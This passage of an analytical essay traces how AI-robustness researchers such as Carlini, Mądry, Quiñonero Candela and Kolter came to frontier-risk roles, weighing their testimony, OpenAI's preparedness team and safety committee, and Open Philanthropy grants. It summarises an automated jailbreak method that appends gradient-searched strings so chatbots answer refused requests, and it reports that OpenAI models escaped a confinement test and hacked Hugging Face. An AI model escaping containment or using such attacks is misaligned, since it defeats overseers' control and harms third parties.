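AI progress best explains why Carlini became worried. He had the evidence about defences by 2018 but became worried only after models improved, and he names capability as the first step in the argument. Bengio became worried for much the same reason without a career of breaking defences. Carlini's experience attacking AI systems may also have contributed, because he already expected safeguards to fail when language models began to impress him.

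Attacking systems also seems to have influenced which dangers Carlini takes most seriously. He lists cyberattacks first, and he works on the misuse of models by people, while admitting that he doesn't know how to study models with aims of their own. This focus may come more from computer security in general than from work on adversarial images, since a specialist in computer viruses who watched the same models improve might have listed similar dangers.

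A sceptic would point out that nearly all of this comes from Carlini, who has worked since March 2025 for Anthropic, a company that sells language models. He acknowledges the conflict in *Are large language models worth it?*, where he says that he would gain financially if such models succeed and that readers should take this into account. He believes he would quit if he thought the harms outweighed the benefits, but nobody can check that from outside. It also suits Anthropic for him to argue that the models are powerful, that the risks are real but probably not fatal, and that safety researchers at companies like his are the people to deal with them. He also has a reason to exaggerate how sure his younger self was of being right, because he wrote the essay to persuade that younger self and a sharper contrast makes it more effective.

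His earlier view also suited his employer. At the 2019 dinner he represented Google and argued that a competitor was being too careful. He may still have been sincere in both years, since people also choose employers they agree with. But his remarks of August and September 2024 are better evidence of his views than the later essays, because he was still at Google when he made them. He called language models useful and said that ten years of work on defences had achieved very little, and the second statement did not help a company selling models.

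## What does the record show about Madry, Quiñonero Candela and Kolter at OpenAI?

Carlini explained his change of mind at length. Mądry, Quiñonero Candela and Kolter have said much less about theirs, though all three took posts with more authority over catastrophic risk. Seven months before he began leading OpenAI's preparedness team, Mądry told Congress that he was not very worried about AI ending humanity. It is impossible to tell when Quiñonero Candela formed his view. Kolter warned about language models a year before he joined OpenAI's board. His warning came directly from his robustness work and was more about insecure products than mass deaths.

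### Mądry's research

Mądry started out in the theory of algorithms. In 2011 he and four others, including Paul Christiano, published a faster way to calculate how much traffic a network can carry. Christiano was then a student at MIT. He later became an alignment researcher and is now a member of Kolter's committee. The two had therefore known each other for over a decade when Mądry joined OpenAI, but the paper is not evidence that they discussed AI.

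After the 2017 paper on adversarial training, Mądry's group published its most surprising result in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar, Mądry and colleagues. They slightly altered each photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might be altered until the network classified it as a cat, and then labelled "cat", so most of the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, even though people can't see them.

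That could well make someone worry about advanced AI, because it means a model can pass a test for reasons its developers can't see. The paper used the word "misalignment", but to mean a mismatch between what people count as a small change and the geometry of the data.

### What Mądry told Congress

On March 8, 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, Mądry testified to a House subcommittee. *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023) put robustness first among the risks of AI and applied his field's two main findings, on distribution shift and adversarial manipulation, to the new models. He linked distribution shift to the models' tendency to invent answers to unfamiliar questions. As an example of a model relying too much on its training data, he said ChatGPT had answered that a pound of feathers weighed the same as two pounds of gold, probably because the classic riddle appeared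 so often in that data. On adversarial manipulation, he mentioned users who had coaxed models into declaring love or making threats, most of which he considered harmless.

He added that even experts understood very poorly how far these problems went, but concluded that the risks, though real, were "also manageable". One of the field's leading researchers had applied its results to the best-known AI system in the world, and he asked for audits and better ways for users to check answers. This is about the closest thing in the record to a direct test of whether robustness work makes people fear catastrophe.

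Much of the rest of the statement was about economic dependence. Mądry expected a few companies to supply the base models that everyone else would build on, so one fault could spread widely. If a base model were biased against graduates of a particular high school, every hiring tool built on it would probably inherit the bias. If many banks relied on one model, they might all make the same mistake at once.

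In the transcript of *Advances in AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2023), the chair, Nancy Mace, asked Mądry whether AI could endanger humanity's existence or whether that was just science fiction. He replied that it depended on the kind of catastrophe, and that he was "not too worried" about a "Terminator-style scenario". He was more worried about companies building AI purely for profit and wide adoption, as he thought they had done with social media.

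Later in the hearing, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, imagined a war that automated systems begin and end within a millisecond. Mądry said he was "really worried about that", though less about the war itself than about something going wrong while countries prepared for it, because nobody had a good way to make such fast systems safe. So he took at least one route to mass deaths seriously. He had just described unreliability as the risk he researched, which makes this the best hint of a link between his robustness work and a fear of catastrophe. It is only a hint, because Schmidt raised the subject and Mądry could have picked up the same worry while helping to run an MIT course on AI for generals and other national security leaders.

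The transcript is better evidence of Mądry's view than anything he might recall now, because he was under oath and answering the question at issue. He may have been more anxious than he let on, since a witness before Congress has some reason to sound measured and he was agreeing with Schmidt, who had already dismissed talk of Terminators.

OpenAI released GPT-4 six days after the hearing, and in May Mądry began a leave from MIT to work at OpenAI. At the end of that month, the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The first 50 signatories listed include five people from OpenAI (Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Schulman and Zaremba), but not Mądry, Quiñonero Candela or Kolter. Their absence from the first 50 is very weak evidence about them, since hundreds of other people signed.

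On June 13 Mądry testified again, this time to a Senate subcommittee and in a personal capacity. In this second *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (June 2023), he listed existential risk among the subjects that others had already covered and wrote that he would "not reprise those conversations". He focused instead on damage to democracy. His main example was an AI system posing as a "friend" on Facebook, which chats about sports, films and food and occasionally slips in a political message. One person could run thousands of these without having to recruit volunteers.

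One of Mądry's remedies did come from robustness research. His group had found a way to "immunise" a photograph by using an adversarial example as protection: they added changes too small to see, which make AI editing tools produce poor results when someone tries to alter the photograph. Mądry had applied his methods to the new problem of fake pictures and blackmail.

### Running the preparedness team

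OpenAI announced the preparedness team in October 2023, with Mądry as its head. Three weeks later, the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Mądry resigned the same night, along with researchers Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, and all three came back when Altman did. The episode is good evidence that Mądry was at OpenAI partly out of loyalty to colleagues, since someone there only to guard against catastrophe would have had less cause to resign over Altman's dismissal.

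That December, Madry (2023) explained the team to safety researchers in *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave co-founded. OpenAI already had a Safety Systems team, which dealt with abuse of its current products, and a Superalignment team, which dealt with "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness would deal with "bad people doing bad things with AI" and with how that danger changed as models improved. This definition assigns the team to misuse, the area where robustness research is most relevant. It doesn't quite fit the risks Madry then listed, which included models acting on their own.

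He said the team's concern was "not only existential risks" but anything catastrophic, "whatever catastrophic means for you". He put no probability on any of these risks. He wanted a method for telling whether a given danger was real or "not real yet", and he thought a finding of "not real yet" needed especially good evidence because false reassurance could do so much harm. He had found "not that much science in this space yet". He also asked for some paranoia, since a team that carefully tests everything it can think of may still miss something important. OpenAI would look for dangers it hadn't thought of partly by releasing models gradually and watching what people did with them.

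An audience member objected that the group advising on whether a model was safe would consist entirely of OpenAI staff, who were hardly a random sample of opinion. Mądry answered that OpenAI also took outside advice, and that he disliked groupthink and knew a small set of people with similar experiences was prone to it.

In the talk, Madry treats catastrophe as a serious question to investigate, but it is hard to tell whether he personally expected one. At least one of his concerns predated the job: persuasion, among the first risks on the team's list, had been his chosen subject at the Senate in June. He had left existential risk to others then, but by December assessing catastrophic risk was his job. We would expect that order if the job came before his concern with catastrophe. But GPT-4, the move to OpenAI and a worldwide argument about extinction all fell within the same three months,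 so we can't separate their effects from the dates alone.

### After the preparedness team

OpenAI took Mądry off preparedness in July 2024. The Information, which broke the story, reported that he would work on reasoning and have a "bigger role within the research organization". It also reported that a person who saw the announcement thought the new job was much less prominent. Altman called Mądry's new work a very important research project, according to NDTV. OpenAI told CNBC that Mądry would still do core safety work (NBC Connecticut, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). Less than a week after the reassignment, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman about the company's safety practices. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI who was "empowered at all".

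Some later pages give the wrong date for Mądry's reassignment. AIChief, reporting his 2026 departure, said he was reassigned the previous summer, which would mean that Quiñonero Candela had already led the team and left it before Mądry was moved.

OpenAI made the decision, so it isn't evidence of what Mądry believed, but he chose to stay for almost two more years. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, had resigned that May in protest at the company's priorities, and Miles Brundage, OpenAI's adviser on readiness for very capable AI, left in October. In June 2023 Mądry had told the Senate that AI "merely mimics reasoning—at least as of now". He was now helping to make it reason better, which also makes it more capable of harm.

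In May 2026 Madry left OpenAI to study the economic effects of AI. This seems to have been a return to an old interest, since he had devoted a long part of his March 2023 House statement to who would control the base models and how businesses would come to depend on them. His departure is fairly weak evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was. Someone who believed that AI might soon kill a great many people would be expected to choose work closer to that danger, but he had lost his authority over such work two years before, and someone can think a risk is serious and also think that others are better placed to reduce it.

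Madry's return to OpenAI in November 2026, reported by Money.pl and Wirtualna Polska, is more informative because this time he came back specifically to work on the dangers of AI. Wirtualna Polska's headline quotes him as saying that the jokes are over. A headline is weak evidence, but the quote suggests much more concern than the word "manageable" in his March 2023 House statement. He had been publishing on adversarial examples since 2017, whereas AI systems had become far more capable in the year before he returned, so AI progress explains the return better than his robustness work does. His ties to OpenAI may also explain part of it, because he was rejoining Pachocki, who had resigned with him in 2023.

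### Quiñonero Candela

Quiñonero Candela edited a 2009 book on distribution shift with Masashi Sugiyama, Anton Schwaighofer and Neil Lawrence. In the simplest case, called covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Suppose 80% of the patients in a model's training data are under 60, compared with 50% at the hospital where it will be used. If the model is wrong about 5% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones, its average error is 8% on patients like those in the training data but 12.5% at the hospital.

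Developers can correct for this by weighting each training case by how common such cases are in use, divided by how common they are in training. Younger patients get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and older ones 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted training data give the correct average error of 12.5%, and training on them puts more emphasis on reducing errors for older patients. The method fails if the training data contain no older patients, because no weight can make up for missing cases, or if the same symptoms mean something different at the new hospital.

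By the time the book came out, Quiñonero Candela was already moving away from research. In a LinkedIn post that Obsolete quoted in April 2025, he said he had switched to management in 2009 and had last contributed code 11 years before the post. He led applied machine learning at Facebook and then its work on responsible AI. Karen Hao's 2021 profile of him in *MIT Technology Review* reported that the responsible AI team concentrated on bias, while the company did little about how its algorithms spread misinformation. So his best-documented concern before OpenAI was the social harms of current products, as Mądry's was.

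Altman announced in July 2024 that Quiñonero Candela would take over OpenAI's preparedness team, naming him together with Lilian Weng. That week's news reports quote Altman but do not describe Quiñonero Candela's views on catastrophic risk. The omission is very weak evidence about those views, because a new manager would not normally explain his beliefs in a chief executive's post about a reshuffle, and he may have explained them to colleagues.

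Quiñonero Candela led the preparedness team for about eight months. He left that role to work on healthcare a few weeks before OpenAI released the second version of its preparedness framework in April 2025. A company spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing the new version and would "probably" stay involved in preparedness in some way, but he later became head of recruiting.

OpenAI's needs explain Quiñonero Candela's move into preparedness better than any change in his beliefs does. The company had to fill the post at short notice and had an experienced manager of machine-learning teams available. His knowledge of distribution shift may have helped, but he had not worked on the subject for about 15 years. He may have been privately worried about the risks all along, but he still left the job.

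### Who has led preparedness since?

| From | In charge | Robustness background |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Aleksander Mądry | Yes |
| July 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, at first with Lilian Weng | Yes (Quiñonero Candela) |
| Spring 2025 | Several teams, with governance under Sandhini Agarwal | Not known for it |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Not known for it |
| August 2026 | Subject leads who report to Saachi Jain | Some, as a student of Mądry's |

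While Quiñonero Candela headed the team, Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, managed its day-to-day work. Weng left OpenAI in November 2024.

After Quiñonero Candela's departure, OpenAI spread the testing over several teams and put all decisions about the framework under its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff. Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, chaired the group. The spokesperson told Obsolete that the chair would rotate every year, to combine continuity with fresh views.

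By the end of 2025, OpenAI wanted a single head again. As Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, reported, Altman warned that the job would be "stressful". Scandinaro, whose surname some reports spell differently, got it in February. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. He had been at Anthropic for less than a year, according to StartupTalky. In his own announcement, Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm". That is a plainer statement about catastrophe than Mądry made in his talk, and it comes from someone with no known research on robustness. (It is also what anyone would be expected to write on taking such a job.)

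OpenAI's safety structure changed again in July 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president. The *Financial Times* then reported that the preparedness team no longer existed, which OpenAI denied. Constantin pointed out that no single team could see every risk at once because the work was divided by subject.

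Jain, the new head of safety, also has some background in robustness research. In 2021 she, Mądry, Hadi Salman and Eric Wong published a method for proving that a sticker of a certain size can't change an image classifier's answer, wherever an attacker places it. Her later work at OpenAI is a more obvious reason for her promotion, though.

### Kolter's robustness work

Kolter has stayed closer to robustness than the other two. In a 2017 paper, he and Wong proved that no attack changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could raise the error rate of a network that read handwritten digits above 5.8%. Steinhardt's group could only guarantee an error rate of at most 35% for the same size of change. But such proofs had to follow the effect of a change through every layer, which for large networks was too slow or gave limits too loose to be useful.

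In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter got around this with a method called randomised smoothing, which treats the network as a sealed box. Instead of classifying a picture once, they make many copies, add random noise to each, classify them all and take the most common answer. If the winning class gets at least a share $p$ of the votes, no change smaller than $R$ can alter the result:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

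Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For $p$ = 90% that number is 1.28, so with $\sigma$ = 0.5 the guarantee covers changes up to 0.64, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The method works because two nearly identical pictures have nearly identical distributions of noisy copies, so the votes can't differ by much.

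In the earlier example of a 10,000-pixel picture, moving every pixel by 0.01 is a change of size 1, which is too large for this guarantee. More noise would extend the guarantee but also make the picture harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers despite changes of up to 0.5 for 49% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that most earlier proofs could not cover.

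Kolter then turned to language models. In July 2023, he, Andy Zou, Carlini and colleagues published an automated way to make a chatbot answer requests it had been trained to refuse. Their program adds a string of characters to the request and uses gradients to find substitutions that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. It tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Strings found on models with public parameters also worked on some commercial chatbots with secret parameters.

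Kolter told *Wired* at the time that he and his colleagues knew of no way to patch the flaw. In the paper, they judged the immediate harm to be small because dangerous text was already easy to find, but they expected the risks to grow as people let such systems act on their own. Both statements came a year before OpenAI appointed him, so the appointment can't have prompted them. Their argument also starts from a failed defence and ends with a warning about more capable AI, as one would expect if robustness work had caused the concern.

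Two things weaken that reading. The warning was about growing risk in general and did not mention anything like mass deaths. And Kolter was not working alone. Zou and another author, Zifan Wang, were also affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, which had published its statement on extinction two months earlier, so the worry about where this would lead may have been theirs first. (Open Philanthropy, a funder that takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously, had by then given grants for both Kolter's and Mądry's robustness research.)

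Kolter much more clearly got his position through robustness work. When OpenAI announced in August 2024 that he would join its board, it cited his research on the robustness of classifiers and on automated ways to test models. He had also just co-founded Gray Swan AI with Zou and Matt Fredrikson, which gave him a commercial reason to take attacks on models seriously. Personal connections may also have helped, since he knew OpenAI's founders well enough to attend its launch party in 2015.

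Kolter gave his fullest public account of the job in a November 2025 interview with the Associated Press. He stressed that the committee had to consider everything that could go wrong with widely used AI systems, including effects on users' mental health, and not just existential risks. Mądry had said much the same of his own team two years earlier. Kolter also said that very few people, even in machine learning, had foreseen how fast both capabilities and risks would grow. If he includes himself among those who did not foresee this, then AI progress changed his view of the danger, and his robustness work had not prepared him for it.

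### What can Kolter's committee stop?

When the Safety and Security Committee started in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was a member, so he was helping to oversee his own management. Mądry was also a member until he lost the preparedness job. In September OpenAI removed Altman from the committee, made Kolter its chair and gave it, together with the full board, the authority to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

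The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. To satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed that the committee would remain part of the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can demand extra safeguards, and it can halt a release even if the model is below the thresholds in OpenAI's own framework. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, whose meetings he may attend as an observer. This separation is meant to ensure that the person deciding whether a model is safe is not also responsible for the profits from selling it.

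According to 凤凰网, the committee also had the final say over Astra, which OpenAI released at the start of September 2026. It is not publicly known whether the committee has ever used its power to stop a model. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press, citing confidentiality.

A veto over releases also comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. Constantin recounted that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test meant to confine them and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This happened during testing, when the committee would still be waiting for results. The committee can also review how the company develops models, so it could have asked for a more secure test environment. But it would have needed to know that the existing one was weak, and it depends largely on management for that kind of information.

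By September Kolter had not commented publicly on this or other recent incidents, and OpenAI had not answered reporters' questions about his position. A board member who handles confidential information has good reasons to keep quiet, so his silence is weak evidence of how worried he is. Christiano, the committee's newest member, has been more open. He wrote on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. This suggests that members can publish such views, at least when they join.

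## Did funders worried about catastrophe draw robustness researchers in?

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a funder worried about catastrophe, was paying for Mądry's and Kolter's robustness research well before they took posts at OpenAI. This timing fits the idea that money drew them in, but most of the other researchers who received similar grants stayed at universities. After accepting the largest of these grants, Mądry told Congress that he was not very worried about AI ending humanity.

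### The robustness grants

Open Philanthropy gave MIT $1.43 million over three years for Mądry's research "on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety". It made similar grants for at least ten other researchers, all under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

| Researcher | University | Amount | Date | Later career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | 2019–2021 | Frontier-risk roles at OpenAI |
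| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | 2019–2021 | Chair of OpenAI's safety committee |
| David Wagner | Berkeley | $330,000 | 2019–2021 | University research |
| Dawn Song | Berkeley | $330,000 | 2019–2021 | University research |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | 2019–2021 | University research |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | 2019–2021 | Public research |
| Cihang Xie | Santa Cruz | $265,000 and $114,000 | January 2021 and January 2023 | University research |
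| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | August 2021 | OpenAI |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | August 2021 | OpenAI |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | August 2021 | University research |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | July 2022 | University research |

The grants to Mądry, Kolter, Tsipras, Santurkar, Jia and Raghunathan total about $3.08 million, and all the grants in the table total about $5.01 million. These totals exclude an earlier award that Open Philanthropy made to Raghunathan in August 2021.

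Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), an entry in a database built from the funder's records, gives the date of the Stanford grants, and Longterm Wiki's *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* gives the date of Jia's. The six grants marked 2019–2021 are harder to date. Catherine Olsson, who helped investigate all six, joined the funder around the start of 2019 and was writing papers at Anthropic by the end of 2021. The six grants closely resemble Open Philanthropy's first grant for Xie, which Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* dates to January 2021, so they were probably made around then.

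Xie's second grant put $114,000 towards the salaries and other costs of two graduate students. If that covered one year, Kolter's grant, at $110,000 a year, would have paid for about two students at a time, and Mądry's for about eight. These were useful amounts, but neither professor depended on this funder to work on robustness. Mądry's paper on adversarial training came out in 2017. According to CPS-VO's *SaTC*, a record of an American public grant, MIT also had government money for adversarially robust machine learning from August 2018 to July 2021. The stated reasons for that grant were ordinary ones, such as the use of AI in health care and finance.

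### What the funder hoped for

Open Philanthropy said publicly that it wanted more researchers to think about catastrophe. Karnofsky, who was running the organisation, explained the plan in 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution had, or more. He wanted leading machine-learning researchers to "play leading roles in thinking through potential risks", but thought their field gave them little incentive to do so.

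Karnofsky also argued that work on concrete technical problems could be worth funding even if the solutions proved useless, because it would build a community of people who might later work on the risks of advanced AI. By that reasoning, a grant for research on altered photographs could succeed by getting the researcher to think about those risks. His staff had asked 35 AI researchers to talk and had spoken with 25 of them. Most had not spent much time on the risks, though most of those with a view seemed broadly supportive.

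Daniel Dewey, the programme officer, carried out the plan. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), he illustrated misalignment with an adversarial example, a picture of a panda altered to fool a classifier, though he said it did not show the whole problem. He described a "personal, hands-on approach" in which staff talked at length with professors about where their interests met the funder's. After a workshop for grantees and possible grantees, he reported that people "quickly jumped on board" and were approaching questions close to their old ones from an angle more useful for advanced AI. This is the most direct evidence that contact with the funder changed what academics worked on, but it is an early judgement by the man in charge of the programme, and he did not name any of the researchers.

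Open Philanthropy explained one security grant more fully than Mądry's or Kolter's. It gave Stanford $100,000 for work by Dan Boneh and a doctoral student, Florian Tramèr, who later led the 2020 paper on adaptive attacks. It expected such grants to move the field in a direction that suited its interest in reducing AI risk, and called this one "a small nudge". It also had a technical reason to care about the subject. *AI Fellowship*, its page for doctoral students, says that adversarial examples reveal a mismatch between the concepts a system has learned and the ones people wanted it to learn. Such a mismatch could do great harm in a very influential system, especially if it affected the system's objective.

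Some of the money went to events where robustness researchers met. *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, a workshop organised by Chen, Xie, Song and colleagues, brought researchers together at a major conference in May 2021. Its *Call for Papers* listed "Futuristic concerns about AI safety" alongside standard topics such as formal verification, and Open Philanthropy paid for a $1,000 best-paper prize. The prize was too small to make anyone change career, but it did help to put the subject in front of people who might otherwise have ignored it.

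Researchers did not have to share the funder's fears to receive a grant. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that Open Philanthropy had funded many people who disagreed about the nature of the risks, and considered this an advantage. The fact that Mądry and Kolter took the money is therefore weak evidence of what they believed.

### Catherine Olsson

Olsson helped investigate the grants for nine of the eleven researchers, and she had worked on adversarial examples. In 2018 she was an engineer on Ian Goodfellow's team at Google Brain, and she had previously worked at OpenAI. She told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, that adversarial examples were evidence that current systems don't learn the concepts people hope they will, and that developers would have to fix this before building powerful systems the same way. She thought it very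 unlikely that anyone would defeat a real system by changing every pixel slightly, but she valued the problem as a "toy" on which researchers could sharpen their ideas.

In March 2019, under the name catherio, she made the argument more exact in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) by arguing that if a system is safe only as long as its classifier never makes an obvious mistake, the ease of finding adversarial examples proves that it is unsafe. Two weeks later, Levine's *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (2019) announced her as a new member of Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk.

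As a grantmaker, Olsson worried about much more than images. *Catherine Olsson ’08* (Collins, 2020), a profile in her old school's magazine, says she was concerned with whether, if companies let AI systems run important processes on a large scale and one of those systems pursued a badly mistaken plan, people could still stop the damage from spreading.

Olsson therefore made the same kind of move as the eight better-known people, and did so earlier than Mądry, Kolter or Carlini. She used robustness results to argue for caution about advanced AI, but she had already worked at OpenAI, so the concern may have come first. Her experience also let the funder judge robustness researchers by their own field's standards. Her conversations with Mądry and Kolter while investigating their grants are not public, but given Dewey's hands-on approach, they may have influenced the two men more than the money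 did.

### Who moved after getting the money?

If grants drew people into frontier-risk work, many recipients should have moved into it. Of the eleven recipients in the table, only Mądry and Kolter (18%) clearly did, compared with 19% of the 27 people who wrote the ten landmark papers. This comparison shows no sign of a large effect, but with only eleven recipients, the 95% confidence interval for their share runs from 2% to 52%, so one is still possible.

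Four of the eleven, including Tsipras and Santurkar, went to OpenAI. Those two had been Mądry's doctoral students, though, and people often follow a former supervisor. The other seven stayed in university or public research. Brendel, for example, began leading a group for robust machine learning in 2020, according to a biography accompanying *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. Tramèr became a professor at ETH Zurich. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland was another organiser of the 2021 workshop. He received $350,000 through a scheme for researchers who had lost support when the FTX Future Fund collapsed, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Maryland — Research on Neural Network Generalization*. He had therefore attracted two funders worried about catastrophe, and he too remained a professor.

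The funding explanation looks stronger if one starts from the people who moved. Four of the five landmark authors who moved (Mądry, Kolter, Steinhardt and Hendrycks) had received money from Open Philanthropy before taking their frontier-risk roles. At least three of the 22 others (Wagner, Raghunathan and Tsipras) had also received its money. That is 80% of those who moved and at least 14% of the rest, a minimum because the funder also supported academics under other headings.

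Fame could produce such a gap even if grants had no effect. Suppose a field has 20 famous researchers and 80 others, and a funder backs 16 of the famous ones and 8 of the rest. AI companies later hire a quarter of the famous researchers in both the funded and unfunded groups, and nobody else. Four of the 24 funded researchers get jobs (17%), compared with one of the 76 unfunded ones (1%). Mądry and Kolter were famous for robustness research before they got their grants, so OpenAI had good reason to notice them even without the funding.

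The money was not necessary either. Carlini and Quiñonero Candela worked for large companies before they moved, and neither is known to have received a grant from this funder. Gleave and Krueger had weaker links to it. Dewey mentions large grants to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, where Gleave took a doctorate, and to Bengio's institute in Montreal, where Krueger studied. But Krueger emailed Bengio's group to warn them about AI roughly two years before the Montreal grant.

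Mądry's March 2023 testimony is the best evidence that the funder did not persuade him. He had held the grant for at least a year by then, and probably about two, yet he still played down the danger of extinction. The funder may have made him more willing to consider a job like the one he took that autumn, but nothing he said publicly before taking it suggests that the funder had made him fear extinction.

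### Did the funder choose people who already agreed with it?

Steinhardt and Open Philanthropy influenced each other. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy listed him as a scientific adviser while he was still a doctoral student, and said that its staff had had many informal conversations with him about the future of AI. He had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which the funder later recommended to applicants for its fellowship. He therefore helped persuade it that problems such as distribution shift were worth funding.

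Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records a grant of $1,111,000 over three years from December 2019, so that Steinhardt could pay students to work on robustness and other subjects. The grant came six years after the debate with MIRI that is the first good evidence of his concern. Open Philanthropy also paid $2,351 towards computing costs for him and three colleagues, who were studying attacks that a model's designers had not foreseen.

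Hendrycks's fellowship shows selection even more clearly. In May 2020 (the date given in Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*), he became one of ten fellows chosen from more than 380 applicants. The ten were to receive about $2.3 million over five years, or roughly $230,000 each. Open Philanthropy chose them partly because they wanted to focus their research on AI's long-term effects on the world. Applicants had to explain how their work related to catastrophic risk, and the funder said it could learn more from their motives than from their immediate plans.

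The fellowship therefore went to people who already showed some concern about safety. Hendrycks had published on OOD detection four years earlier and, by his own account, already meant to work on safety then. He also had a scholarship from the National Science Foundation, according to Schmidt Sciences. The fellowship may have given him more freedom, but it came too late to explain his interest in safety.

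His fellow recipients were also chosen for their interest in the long-term effects of AI, but the same support did not lead all of them into safety work. Ethan Perez and Alex Tamkin later joined Anthropic, and Dami Choi joined Steinhardt's Transluce. Peter Henderson and Leqi Liu became professors, and Cody Coleman co-founded a company that helps businesses search images and video.

There is no comparable sign that Mądry and Kolter already sympathized with the funder's views before the grants. They had done some of the best-known work on a subject the funder cared about, which is enough to explain the grants.

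### What employers could offer

Companies could offer far more money than the grants did. In late 2025 OpenAI advertised the job of head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. Mądry's grant had provided about $477,000 a year for a whole research group, and an Open Philanthropy fellow received a stipend of $40,000. But OpenAI posted the advertisement two years after Mądry took the job, and his pay is not public. None of the eight has said that pay was a reason for moving, though few people would say so even if it were.

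Access to models is a better-documented attraction. An outside researcher can usually test a company's model only after its release, and can't see the gradients that make attacks easier to find. In 2025 Kolter joined a $10 million programme from Schmidt Sciences to study why attacks built for one model work on others. As Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* explains, the programme offered its 27 projects computing support from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models through the company's interface for programmers. That is valuable to a university group, but staff at a company can examine a model while there is still time to change it. Carlini gave this as one reason for joining Anthropic. (Kolter was already on OpenAI's board when he received the Schmidt money, so it cannot have drawn him there.)

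Safety frameworks also created jobs that had not existed when Mądry and Kolter got their grants. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of capability thresholds and promised safeguards, in September 2023, and OpenAI announced its preparedness team the next month. A company that promises to act when a model crosses a threshold needs people to test whether it has. This explains why Mądry moved in 2023 rather than in 2019, when robustness research had already exposed most of the same weaknesses, and how someone could take such a job without having become much more worried.

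Open Philanthropy knew that it was competing with companies for the same people. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million, listed adversarial machine learning first among its subjects, and invited people to apply for money to start a university laboratory even if they might go into industry instead. It noted that many researchers had recently switched to safety, but did not credit Open Philanthropy's grants for this.

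The influence of funders and employers also partly overlapped. Dewey described an active partnership with OpenAI as early as 2017, and several of the funder's staff later went to Anthropic. Olsson worked there on interpretability. Karnofsky now helps design the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was moving there to work on the character of its model, Claude. A researcher who got to know the funder's staff in 2020 might have had friends at an AI company a few years later, and grant records would not show whether those friends helped.

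Job offers explain much less about why Hendrycks, Steinhardt, Gleave and Krueger moved into this work. They founded or co-founded their own organisations, so they needed donors more than employers. In 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million, which helped Hendrycks work on catastrophic risk full-time and hire staff.

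## Did robustness methods shape what these researchers did in their new roles?

Robustness researchers brought their testing habits to frontier-risk roles, including stating who the attacker is and judging a system by its worst result instead of its average. Both habits appear in OpenAI's rules for dangerous models, and Kolter still tests AI systems by having people attack them. But Anthropic published similar rules before OpenAI did, and some of these habits are older than research on adversarial examples.

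### Who wrote OpenAI's Preparedness Framework?

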